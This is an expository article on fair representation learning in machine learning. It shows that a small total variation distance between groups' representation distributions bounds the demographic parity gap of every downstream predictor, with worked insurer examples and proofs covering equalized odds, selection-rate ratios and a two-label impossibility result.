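# Why fairness of a learned representation can guarantee fairness of every downstream prediction head

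## One encoder, many prediction heads

Fair representation learning transforms records about people so that later predictions from those records depend little on membership in a protected group, such as a sex, a race or an age band. Often one organisation transforms the records and others make the predictions. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the aim as keeping as much task-relevant information as possible while removing information about the protected attribute. They add that other parties could then, in principle, use the transformed records without any risk of disparate outcomes.

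Suppose a health insurer holds claims, prescriptions and laboratory tests for many patients. It keeps the raw records private, but runs each one through a function and releases the resulting list of numbers. Several firms train models on these lists. One firm predicts hospital admissions, another predicts arthritis claims, and a third has a purpose the insurer never learns. The insurer wants none of these models to treat older and younger patients very differently.

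Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, using the Heritage Health data, which contains insurance claims and physician records for over 60,000 patients. They split the patients into two groups at age 70 and trained a transformation of the records using one outcome, the Charlson Index, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. Then they trained ordinary models on the transformed records to predict ten other outcomes, each recording whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular kind of condition that year. Between 9 and 60 percent of patients had filed such a claim, depending on the condition.

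The insurer in this example is the *data producer*, which builds and releases the representation. Each firm is a *data consumer*, which trains a model on it. In the literature, the two are also called owner and vendor, or producer and user. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives a lending example with the same roles, in which a credit bureau is the producer, a bank is the consumer and a government authority is the regulator that oversees both.

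### The terms, and a table of rates

Let X be everything the producer records about a person. The *encoder* is a function f that maps X to a *representation* Z = f(X). Some encoders also take the protected attribute as input or add randomness, but the argument still holds as long as the consumer sees only Z. A *prediction head*, or head, is any classifier or regressor g that takes Z as input and returns a prediction Ŷ = g(Z). For now, every prediction is yes or no, written 1 or 0.

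The *protected attribute* S is the group membership on which outcomes should not depend, here 0 for patients under 70 and 1 for the rest. The true label Y is whatever the consumer wants to predict. Say that Y = 1 for a patient who goes into hospital within the year, and that the consumer offers a place on a home-nursing programme to everyone for whom its head predicts an admission. The *base rate* of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive, P(Y = 1 | S = s), where the upright bar reads "given". Suppose the head gives these results (the figures are invented):

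| Age group | Base rate | Offered a place | Offered, among those later admitted | Offered, among those not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 (S = 0) | 20% | 24% | 80% | 10% |
| 70 and over (S = 1) | 50% | 45% | 70% | 20% |

*Demographic parity* asks that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. The *demographic parity gap* measures the departure from it:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|

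In the table it is the difference between 24 and 45 percent, or 0.21.

*Equalized odds*, a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only people who share a true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, this requires equal false positive rates across the groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction, and it is 10 percent for one group and 20 percent for the other in the table. With y = 1, it requires equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates, which are 20 and 30 percent in the table. The *equalized odds gap* combines the two differences into one number. Madras and colleagues add them, which gives 0.20 here. Averaging them would give 0.10, so figures from different papers are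 comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

A head can satisfy equalized odds but violate demographic parity. A head that predicted every admission correctly would offer places to 20 percent of the younger patients and 50 percent of the older ones. Its equalized odds gap would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would rise to 0.30, the difference between the base rates.

### Conditional distributions and independence

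These rates describe the behaviour of a single head. A producer who does not know which heads people will train needs a property of Z itself, and two ideas from probability are enough for that.

A *distribution* lists the possible values of a quantity and the probability of each. A *conditional distribution* does the same for part of a population. For example, the distribution of Z given S = 0 shows how often each value of Z occurs among patients under 70. Suppose the encoder assigns each patient one of three codes, a, b or c. The conditional distributions of Z might then be 50 percent a, 30 percent b and 20 percent c among younger patients, and 40, 30 and 30 percent among older patients.

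Z and S are *statistically independent* if the two lists are identical. Knowing a patient's code would then not help you guess the patient's age group any better than you could from the overall group sizes. In the example, the lists differ slightly, so code c is mild evidence that a patient is 70 or over. If the two lists match among patients who were later admitted, and also match among those who were not, then Z and S are independent *conditional on Y*. Demographic parity means that Ŷ and S are independent, and equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues define it, means that they are independent conditional on Y.

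### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the age column and releasing the rest as Z does not make Z independent of age if other columns carry the same information, and in records about people they nearly always do. Hardt and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and attribute its failure to *redundant encodings*, ways of predicting the protected attribute from the remaining features. The classic case is redlining, the denial of financial services to particular neighbourhoods, where address is a proxy for race.

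A sensitive attribute can be predictable from the data even when no single column is a good proxy for it. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such traces, which together can identify gender with high accuracy.

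Suppose two groups are the same size, and each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups but averages that differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the features are independent within each group, the best guess of a person's group from one feature is right about 54 percent of the time. With 100 features, it is right about 84 percent of the time, and with 400, about 98 percent. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) used hospital data with 1,157 features per patient. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy would climb more slowly than in this example, but a producer still cannot expect to find and delete every proxy by inspection.

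Deleting S can even leave the predictions unchanged. If the remaining columns determine S, a model trained without S can reconstruct it and make the same predictions as a model that relied on it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody has recognised them.

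### Indifferent and adversarial consumers

Madras and colleagues describe two kinds of consumer that a producer may want to guard against. The *indifferent* consumer cares about accuracy but not fairness. The *adversarial* consumer wants to discriminate by the protected attribute.

Indifferent firms are probably more common than adversarial ones, and indifference is enough to produce a large gap. Age predicts admission in the table above, so a firm that trains its head only for accuracy will get one that uses any proxy for age in Z. An adversarial firm chooses the head with the largest gap, even if its predictions are poor. That head is the one that matters to the producer, because an upper limit on its gap also applies to every other head trained on Z, including those trained for accuracy.

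A producer could instead ask consumers to promise fair treatment, or write it into a contract. But even a well-meaning consumer may be unable to keep the promise, because a firm that receives Z without S cannot measure its own gap. The producer may also be unable to check. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Representation Learning*, note that the label may be commercially confidential, as when a bank knows who defaulted on a specific type of loan and the credit bureau does not. Testing one sample head also proves little about other heads. In their 2017 paper, McNamara and colleagues observed that earlier methods relied on a particular learner failing to be unfair, and that a consumer interested only in accuracy may have a reason to present a weak learner so that the representation looks fair. Chouldechova and Roth raise a similar concern that, once the representation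 is released, a consumer with a more powerful model than the producer used in training may recover the protected attribute.

Madras and colleagues note that with a guarantee over all heads, the producer does not have to restrict consumers or rely on their goodwill. But a consumer trusted with the raw records and S can always balance accuracy and fairness at least as well by training a fair classifier directly. McNamara and colleagues call this difference in performance the "cost of mistrust". A producer with only one consumer, whom it trusts, has little reason to accept this loss.

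### Where the idea came from

The separation of the two parties goes back to Dwork and colleagues. In their example, an advertising network sorts website visitors into 66 market segments, and a credit card company uses the segment to decide which card to show. Only the network is trusted, and fairness means that similar individuals must get similar probabilities of landing in each segment. They noted that this property survives *post-processing*, meaning that similar individuals still get similar treatment whatever function anyone later applies to the segments. But someone must supply a measure of how similar any two people are for the task, which they count among the most challenging aspects of their scheme. They also left open how to treat people outside the original set.

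Zemel and colleagues, including Dwork, turned the scheme into a learning problem in 2013, and Chouldechova and Roth credit them with introducing fair representations. Their encoder assigns each person, with certain probabilities, to a set of *prototypes*, typical points in the space of records. Training adjusts the prototypes towards three goals: members of the two groups should be assigned to each prototype at equal rates, the prototypes should allow a good reconstruction of the original record, and they should predict the label well. They proposed using the result "in a black-box fashion to turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

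In their experiment on census data, with gender as the protected attribute, men's and women's probabilities of being assigned to any one prototype differed by at most 0.0027. They then took a representation trained to predict income and used it to predict age. Compared with a model trained on the raw records, accuracy fell by less than 7 percent and the demographic parity gap fell by more than 97 percent. But the paper's derivation covers only linear heads, which take a weighted sum of the assignment probabilities. For these heads, equal average assignments to the prototypes give equal average predictions. A more flexible head, which uses each person's full list of probabilities, could still give the groups different average predictions.

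In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) replaced the prototypes with a neural network encoder and the comparison of averages with a second network, the *adversary*. The adversary learns to predict S from Z, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail. Edwards and Storkey tested the method on the census data and on about 100,000 hospital records, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was race. They also described the practical advantage of letting one party make the representation fair and another build the best predictive model.

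The Heritage Health experiment of 2018 tested how well the adversarial method carries over to tasks unknown during training. On seven of the ten new tasks, heads trained on the representation of Madras and colleagues had the smallest equalized odds gap of the five methods compared. But gaps remained. On one task the gap was 0.199, against 0.419 for a model trained on the raw records, and on another it was 0.439 against 0.510. Adversarial training reduced the unfairness of heads trained without regard to fairness, but this is much weaker than a limit on how unfair any head can be.

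*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation model as ε-fair if the demographic parity gap is at most ε for every downstream model and task.

### The central claim and the producer's choices

What makes such a goal reachable is a short mathematical fact about the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event: **if the distributions of Z in the two groups lie within a total variation distance ε of each other, then every yes-or-no head that takes only Z as its input has a demographic parity gap of at most ε.**

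In the three-code encoder, code c has probability 0.20 in one group and 0.30 in the other. No event differs by more, so the distance between the groups is 0.10. A consumer can build exactly eight yes-or-no rules on three codes, from accepting nobody to accepting everybody. Accepting only code a gives acceptance rates of 50 and 40 percent, accepting a and b gives 80 and 70 percent, and accepting a and c gives 70 percent in both groups. None of the eight rules has a gap above 0.10, whatever label the consumer wants to predict.

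A producer who wants to rely on this fact first has to choose a fairness criterion, because a representation with a small demographic parity gap may still leave a large equalized odds gap. Next, the producer needs a distance between distributions that covers the heads consumers will train. A distance that compares only averages, for instance, doesn't cover flexible heads. Finally, the producer has to decide how much accuracy to give up, which depends heavily on how much the base rates differ.

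With those settled, the producer has to train an encoder and audit it with fresh adversaries. The producer scores each adversary by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, so 0.5 is chance. An audit on a finite sample can miss unfairness, so the producer also has to decide how to compute a *certificate*, a number that bounds the unfairness of every head with a stated confidence. Finally, the producer has to set the terms of the handover, including what other data the consumers may combine with Z. The terms also have to cover *distribution shift*, when the people a head is used on differ from those on whom the producer certified the encoder, because no useful representation is fair for every population.

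## The bound and its proof

Suppose first that the insurer succeeds completely, so that Z has exactly the same distribution among patients under 70 as among patients aged 70 and over. Then no head can produce a demographic parity gap. To see why, take any yes-or-no head g and collect every value of Z for which it returns a positive prediction:

A = {z : g(z) = 1}

A patient gets a positive prediction exactly when the patient's representation falls in A. Because Z and S are independent, this happens with the same probability in both groups:

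P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) = P(Z ∈ A | S = 1) = P(g(Z) = 1 | S = 1)

The only technical condition is that the set A has a probability. A head that meets this condition is called *measurable*, and any head that runs on a computer qualifies. The argument also works for heads with more than two outputs, such as a model that predicts the cost of a patient's care. Each range of costs corresponds to a set of representations for which the prediction falls in that range, and Z is equally likely to be in that set for both groups. So g(Z) is independent of S for every measurable g.

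An encoder that maps records to representations at random achieves exact independence, so there is no unfairness to certify, but its output is useless to consumers, as Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) note in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*. An encoder that keeps useful information will usually leave some difference between the groups, and the producer then needs to know how large a gap in downstream predictions that difference allows.

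### The approximate case

Suppose the insurer's encoder assigns each patient to one of four cells, with these (invented) probabilities:

| Age group | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 (S = 0) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70 and over (S = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A head on this representation is still just a set A of accepted cells, and its demographic parity gap is the difference between the probabilities that the two groups give to that set. In symbols, the total variation distance is

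TV = max over all sets A of |P(Z ∈ A | S = 0) − P(Z ∈ A | S = 1)|

With infinitely many sets, the maximum becomes a supremum, the smallest number that none of the differences exceeds. The head's set is one of the sets in this maximum, so its gap cannot be larger than TV, which completes the proof. Madras and colleagues prove the same inequality by taking the maximum over yes-or-no functions instead of sets, since a head is such a function.

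With a finite number of cells there is no need to try every set. The difference is largest when A contains exactly the cells that are more likely for one group. Both rows of the table sum to 1, so whatever group 0 has in excess in some cells, group 1 must have in excess in the others. TV is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10

Four cells allow sixteen yes-or-no heads. Cells 2 and 3 are equally common in the two groups, so accepting or rejecting them doesn't change the gap. Eight of the heads accept only one of cells 1 and 4, and each of these has a gap of exactly 0.10. Accepting only cell 1, for example, gives places to 40 percent of the younger patients and 30 percent of the older ones. The other eight heads accept both cells or neither, and have no gap. Accepting only cells 1 and 4, for example, gives places to half of each group.

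The head that accepts only cell 1 also shows that the bound is *tight*, meaning no smaller bound holds for every head. The same construction works for any representation, since a head that accepts z wherever it is more likely in group 0 than in group 1 has a gap equal to TV. Gitiaux and Rangwala define a demographic parity certificate at level δ as a guarantee that no classifier on Z has a gap above δ. Because the bound is tight, TV is the smallest δ that a producer can truthfully certify. An insurer that promised 0.09 for the four-cell encoder would be wrong about half of the possible heads.

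The bound can be very loose for a particular head. If hospital admissions were concentrated in cells 1 and 4, a firm predicting them would accept both cells and have no gap, although the insurer had promised only a gap of at most 0.10.

### Heads that make random decisions

The bound also holds for heads that give a probability instead of a definite yes or no. For example, a firm with too few places on its nursing programme might hold a lottery in which a patient with representation z gets a place with probability g(z). The firm could do this by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 for each patient and offering a place if u is below g(z). For any fixed u, this rule is an ordinary yes-or-no head, so the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates lies between −TV and TV. The difference for the whole lottery is the average of these differences over u, so it lies in the same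 range.

In the example, a firm might accept everyone in cell 1 and a random half of the patients in cell 4. It then accepts 45 percent of the younger patients and 40 percent of the older ones, a gap of 0.05. Madras and colleagues use this extension to connect their theorem to neural networks, treating the network's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of a positive decision.

The draw must be independent of S once Z is known. If the firm uses a waiting list ordered by date of birth in place of a random draw, the order carries information about age that Z does not contain. The gap can then reach 1 even if Z is exactly independent of S.

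### The same number as a guessing game

The total variation distance also measures how well someone could guess a patient's age group from Z. Let h be an adversary that takes Z and returns a guess, 0 or 1. Its balanced accuracy is

BA(h) = ½ × [P(h(Z) = 0 | S = 0) + P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1)]

The first probability equals 1 − P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 0). Substituting this and rearranging gives

2 × BA(h) − 1 = P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 1) − P(h(Z) = 1 | S = 0)

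The right-hand side is the difference in acceptance rates that h would produce if a firm used its guesses as decisions. Now let h range over all possible adversaries. The largest value of the right-hand side is TV, since an adversary whose difference comes out negative can swap its two guesses. The largest value on the left belongs to the optimal adversary, h*. Therefore

TV = 2 × BA(h*) − 1

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) gives the form of the optimal adversary, which guesses the group in which the observed z is more likely. In the four-cell example, it guesses "under 70" in cell 1 and "70 or over" in cell 4. Cells 2 and 3 are equally likely in both groups, so either guess is optimal there. If it guesses "under 70" in both, it correctly classifies 90 percent of the younger patients and 20 percent of the older ones. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.55, and 2 × 0.55 − 1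 = 0.10.

Ordinary accuracy would not work here in place of balanced accuracy. Suppose 80 percent of the insurer's patients are under 70. Even in cell 4, where older patients are over-represented, two thirds of the patients are under 70. The guesser with the highest ordinary accuracy therefore always guesses "under 70". It is right for 80 percent of patients, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that Z contains no information about age, although eight of the sixteen heads have a gap of 0.10. The optimal adversary of McNamara and colleagues instead compares the share of older patients at each z with their share overall. In cell 4 these shares are 33 percent and 20 percent, so it guesses "70 or over".

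A balanced accuracy below 0.5 also indicates that the representation contains information about the sensitive attribute, because reversing the guesses of an adversary that scores 0.45 gives one that scores 0.55. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, call the reversed version an "anti-classifier" and warn that a fairness measure that checks only one direction can miss it.

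### Turning an unfair head into an adversary

Madras and colleagues prove the bound without computing a distance at all. They give the adversary the following score to maximise, where E₀ and E₁ are averages over Z in the two groups:

L(h) = E₀[1 − h] + E₁[h] − 1

This is 2 × BA(h) − 1 in another notation. They prove that the optimal adversary's score is at least the demographic parity gap of every head g. The proof has three steps.

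1. Suppose g accepts group 0 more often than group 1. Its gap is E₀[g] − E₁[g], which equals E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1.
2. Build an adversary that guesses the opposite of g's decision, h = 1 − g. Wherever g accepts, h guesses group 0, and wherever g rejects, h guesses group 1. Putting this h into the score gives E₀[g] + E₁[1 − g] − 1, which is exactly the gap of g. (If g favours group 1 instead, use h = g.)
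3. The optimal adversary scores at least as well as this one, so its score is at least the gap of g.

For the firm that accepts only cell 1, the matching adversary predicts "under 70" in cell 1 and "70 or over" everywhere else. It correctly classifies 40 percent of the younger patients and 70 percent of the older ones, so its balanced accuracy is again 0.55 and its score is 0.10, the same as the firm's gap.

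Madras and colleagues point out that the adversary in this proof needs only the decisions of g, not Z itself. But if a producer trains an adversary on the outputs of one sample head, even the best such adversary can find only that head's gap. If the sample head accepts cells 1 and 4, its decisions carry no information about age, and the adversary scores zero. Another firm can still accept cell 1 alone and produce a gap. An adversary has to receive Z itself to account for that firm.

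The proof also requires the adversary to be optimal. Any adversary's score shows that some head, namely the one that copies the adversary's guesses, has a gap at least that large, but other heads may have larger gaps. For example, an adversary that guesses "under 70" for everybody scores zero on the four-cell encoder, but the insurer would be wrong to promise a gap of zero on that basis. Jovanović and colleagues stress that approximating the optimal adversary, or TV itself, is hard, and a producer with only a finite sample has to use statistical methods to bound TV from above.

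Jovanović and colleagues credit the inequality to three papers. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, first linked the fairness of decisions to the balanced error of a guesser, which is 1 minus its balanced accuracy, but their theorem concerns the ratio of the groups' acceptance rates. Menon and Williamson proved that, for any single classifier, the difference in acceptance rates equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. McNamara and colleagues then used the lowest balanced error any guesser can achieve from the representation, which gave a tight bound for every head at once. In the example that error is 0.45, so the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. Madras and colleagues put the result in the adversarial form above, which a producer can use directly as a training objective.

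### A small difference can hide a large ratio

The bound limits the difference between two acceptance rates. In some settings people care more about their ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher one, and here the guarantee is much weaker. The following heads all use the four-cell representation:

| Cells accepted | Under 70 | 70 and over | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
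| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A firm that accepts only cell 4 offers places to older patients at twice the rate of younger ones, and it does so within the insurer's limit of 0.10. The pattern follows from the bound. Let r be the higher of the two rates. The lower rate is at least r − TV, and dividing by r gives

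ratio ≥ 1 − TV / r

The guarantee allows a ratio as low as 0.50 when r = 0.20, but no lower than 0.89 when r = 0.90. Its limit on the ratio is therefore weakest when the consumer is selective, as employers and scholarship committees usually are.

The ratio also depends on which decision counts as positive. The firm that accepts only cell 4 refuses 90 percent of younger patients and 80 percent of older ones, so its ratio is 0.89 for refusals but 0.50 for acceptances. The difference is 0.10 in both cases.

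The best-known standard for ratios comes from American employment practice. Under the four-fifths rule, also called the 80 percent rule, a selection process shows *disparate impact* if the disadvantaged group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the other group's. Feldman and colleagues adopt a version of this rule, which they attribute to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for workplace discrimination. They note that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, since an employer can argue business necessity. They also note that the Supreme Court has resisted reducing the concept to a fixed formula. The commission may soon change its own position. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring.

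Suppose the four cells described job applicants. The inequality guarantees a ratio of at least 0.8 only if TV is at most a fifth of the higher selection rate. With a TV of 0.10, the guarantee covers only employers who select at least half of the applicants in the group with the higher rate. An employer who selects 5 percent of that group would need a representation with a TV of 0.01 or less.

The theorem of Feldman and colleagues states the same threshold in terms of the lower selection rate, β. Disparate impact is possible when someone can guess the protected attribute with a balanced error of ½ − β/8 or less, which corresponds to a TV of β/4 or more. For β = 0.10, the threshold is an error of 0.4875. Someone can guess the attribute from the four-cell representation with an error of 0.45, so the representation fails, as the head that accepts only cell 4 shows. As β approaches zero, the threshold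 approaches ½, the error of a coin toss, and no useful representation can pass. Feldman and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes its discrimination harder to detect.

A producer who has to guarantee a ratio needs a different bound. McNamara and colleagues prove a tight one, based on the value of Z at which membership of the favoured group is most likely. In a table of cells, the bound is the smallest ratio between the two groups' probabilities in any one cell, which here is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50, in cell 4. No head can have a lower ratio, because its acceptance rates are sums over cells and no cell has a ratio below 0.50.

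This condition is demanding because it applies to every cell, however rare. Suppose a fifth cell contained one in a thousand older patients and no younger ones. It would add at most 0.001 to TV, but a head that accepted only this cell would have a ratio of zero. Menon and Williamson conclude more generally that even a balanced error arbitrarily close to ½ does not rule out disparate impact. A large difference in rates, however, always implies a poor ratio. If a head's rates differ by d, their ratio is at most 1 − d, because the higher rate cannot exceed 1.

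### What the proof assumes

The argument for the TV bound is short, and it uses four premises:

1. The head takes only Z as input when it makes a prediction. A firm that also has dates of birth can offer places to everyone aged 70 or over and nobody else, which gives a gap of 1 whatever the insurer did. Extra columns that look harmless can have the same effect. Let Z be a fair coin toss, and let a second column record whether the coin matches the patient's age group. Each column on its own is independent of age, but together they reveal it exactly.

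2. The encoder is fixed. The distance of 0.10 belongs to one particular function from records to cells. If the producer retrains the encoder, or lets a consumer adjust it while training a head, the probabilities in the table change and the old number no longer applies.

3. The population is the one the producer measured. A firm that uses its head only on patients with diabetes faces a different table, perhaps with a much larger distance. A change in the relative size of the groups does no harm by itself, because both rows of the table are conditional on age group. If the insurer's share of older patients rises from 20 to 50 percent and nothing changes within each group, TV stays at 0.10.

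4. The criterion is demographic parity. A small TV does not limit the equalized odds gap, because the groups' cell probabilities may differ by far more than 0.10 among patients with the same true label. The guarantee is also an average over each group. Chouldechova and Roth point out that criteria of this kind give no meaningful guarantee to individuals, or to smaller subgroups such as women over 70.

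The bound holds for every function of Z, so it covers any head that takes only Z as input, from a single threshold to a very large neural network. It holds regardless of the data used to train the head, even if that data is scarce or full of past discrimination. The consumer may even know the age of every patient in its training set, as long as the finished head takes only Z as input. The bound also doesn't depend on the consumer's aim, so the producer does not need to know which label the head predicts.

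More computing power does not let a consumer exceed the bound either. Chouldechova and Roth's concern about consumers with stronger models applies when the producer measured unfairness with a weaker one. The true TV already covers the strongest possible model, so a better learner can only come closer to the worst head the producer has accounted for.

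## Choosing the fairness criterion

Demographic parity compares how often two groups receive positive predictions, regardless of whether those predictions are right. A head can therefore be always right about one group and always wrong about the other, even when the encoder gives Z exactly the same distribution in both groups.

To see this, let Z be a fair coin toss for every patient, recorded as 0 or 1. Suppose that patients under 70 go into hospital exactly when their coin shows 1, and patients aged 70 and over exactly when theirs shows 0. In symbols, Y = Z in group 0 and Y = 1 − Z in group 1. The coin is fair in both groups, so TV is zero and no head has a demographic parity gap. The head g(Z) = Z gives these results:

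| Age group | Base rate | Offered a place | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 (S = 0) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 70 and over (S = 1) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The equalized odds gap, measured as a sum, is 2, the largest possible value. An indifferent firm could easily end up with this head. If 95 percent of the patients are under 70, the head is right for 95 percent of patients, and no other head on Z is as accurate.

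Z and S are independent overall, but not among patients with the same label. An adversary given only Z cannot predict a patient's age group better than chance, but one also given Y is always right, because Z and Y match for younger patients and differ for older ones.

### Equal error rates for one label

The remedy is to align Z across the groups within each value of Y. Let TV₀ be the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z among people with Y = 0, and TV₁ the same distance among people with Y = 1. The proof for demographic parity then works within each label. A head's false positive rates are the probabilities that Z falls in its accepted set among people with Y = 0, so they differ by at most TV₀. Its true positive rates differ by at most TV₁, and so do its false negative rates. Adding the two gives

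equalized odds gap ≤ TV₀ + TV₁

Madras and colleagues prove this bound in adversarial form, with an adversary that receives Y as well as Z. Write E₀₁ for the average over people in group 0 with label 1, and so on. The adversary maximises

L(h) = E₀₀[1 − h] + E₁₀[h] + E₀₁[1 − h] + E₁₁[h] − 2

Suppose a head g has higher false positive and false negative rates in group 0 than in group 1. An adversary can then predict the group as 1 − g(z) when y = 0 and as g(z) when y = 1. The y = 0 terms of its score are E₀₀[g] + E₁₀[1 − g], which equals 1 plus the difference in false positive rates. The y = 1 terms are E₀₁[1 − g] + E₁₁[g], which equals 1 plus the difference in false negative rates. Adding all four terms and subtracting 2 gives the equalized odds gap of g. If group 1 has the higher rate for either type of error, the adversary reverses its predictions for the corresponding label. The optimal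 adversary scores at least as high as this one, so its score is an upper bound on the gap of every head.

The adversary's optimal score is exactly TV₀ + TV₁, but sometimes no head has a gap that large. The adversary can use a different rule for each label, while a head does not receive Y and must apply one rule to everyone. For a single error rate the bound is tight, since some head has false positive rates that differ between the groups by exactly TV₀. A producer who cares only about *equal opportunity*, which requires one of the two equalities, can therefore work with one distance.

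Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, call this approach conditional alignment and study what it does to demographic parity. If TV₀ and TV₁ are both zero, every head has one true positive rate t and one false positive rate f, shared by both groups. A group with base rate p then receives positive predictions at the rate p × t + (1 − p) × f. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

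demographic parity gap = |p₀ − p₁| × |t − f|

Since t and f lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed the difference between the base rates. Zhao and colleagues prove this bound and point out that a perfect predictor reaches it. When the alignment is approximate, the bound rises by at most the larger of TV₀ and TV₁.

In the nursing example, the base rates were 20 and 50 percent. A head with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent in both groups offers places to 24 percent of younger patients and 45 percent of older ones, a demographic parity gap of 0.21. The head in the first table of rates had the same gap but an equalized odds gap of 0.20, so equalising the error rates did not reduce the demographic parity gap. In the census data that Zhao and colleagues use, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women have high incomes, so an encoder aligned for income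 could still allow a demographic parity gap of about 0.20.

Conditional alignment also limits differences in overall accuracy between groups. Zhao and colleagues show that when a head satisfies equalized odds, the groups' error rates differ by |p₀ − p₁| times the difference between the head's false positive and false negative rates. The nursing head above is wrong for 12 percent of younger patients and 15 percent of older ones.

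### The guarantee covers only the label used

The distances TV₀ and TV₁ are specific to one label. Suppose Z has two parts, the admission label Y and a fair coin C. Among people with the same Y, Z has the same distribution in both groups, so every head satisfies equalized odds for Y. Suppose a second firm wants to predict another label, Y′, which equals C for younger patients and 1 − C for older ones. The head that returns C has an equalized odds gap of 0 for Y and 2 for Y′.

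The Heritage Health experiment involved the same change of label. Madras and colleagues trained the encoder with the equalized odds objective for the Charlson Index, so the theorem would not have applied to the ten new labels even with an optimal adversary during training. The smallest gap, 0.019, was on trauma claims, but a model trained on the raw records had a gap of only 0.020 there, so the encoder did little to reduce it.

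A producer also needs the label to measure the two distances. A credit bureau that does not know who defaulted on a bank's loans cannot certify equalized odds for default.

### Two labels on one population

A producer who knows two labels in advance might try to align Z for both. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove a limit on this. Their theorem concerns two labels on the same population, where a person's record determines each label and at least one label has unequal base rates. If the labels are neither identical nor exact opposites, no representation has all three of these properties:

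- Every head satisfies equalized odds for one label.
- Every head also satisfies equalized odds for the other label.
- Some head predicts the first label perfectly, and some head predicts the second perfectly.

The published statement excludes only identical labels, but it should also exclude opposite labels. If the producer releases Y as the representation, heads can predict both Y and 1 − Y perfectly, and all four possible heads satisfy equalized odds for both labels.

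The proof divides each group into four sets according to the two labels. Suppose the labels are hospital admission and an arthritis claim, with these (invented) shares:

| Set | Under 70 | 70 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and claim | 8% | 20% |
| Admission only | 12% | 30% |
| Claim only | 16% | 10% |
| Neither | 64% | 40% |

A head that predicts arthritis claims perfectly satisfies equalized odds on admissions, because it accepts 40 percent of each age group among patients with an admission and 20 percent of each among the rest. A head that predicts admissions perfectly fails equalized odds on arthritis claims, with a gap of about 0.60. Among patients with a claim, it accepts 33 percent of the younger group and 67 percent of the older one. Among patients without a claim, it accepts 16 percent of the younger group and 43 percent of the older one.

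Lechner and colleagues show that passing both tests would force the base rates to be equal. The argument runs as follows.

1. If the arthritis head passes on admissions, the ratio of "admission and claim" to "admission only" is the same in both groups, and so is the ratio of "claim only" to "neither".
2. If the admissions head passes on arthritis claims, the ratio of "admission and claim" to "claim only" is the same in both groups, and so is the ratio of "admission only" to "neither".
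3. These ratios link all four sets. The shares in each group add up to 1, so each set must have the same share in both groups.
4. A label's base rate is the sum of two of these shares, so both labels have equal base rates, which contradicts the assumption.

In the two exceptions, everyone falls into two sets that no ratio in the list connects. The sets are either "admission and claim" and "neither", which makes the labels identical, or "admission only" and "claim only", which makes them opposites.

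The proof assumes perfect accuracy so that each label is itself a head on Z. Requiring every head to be fair for both labels then includes the two tests above. Without perfect accuracy, the proof does not apply. For example, a constant Z satisfies equalized odds for every label because its only heads accept everybody or nobody.

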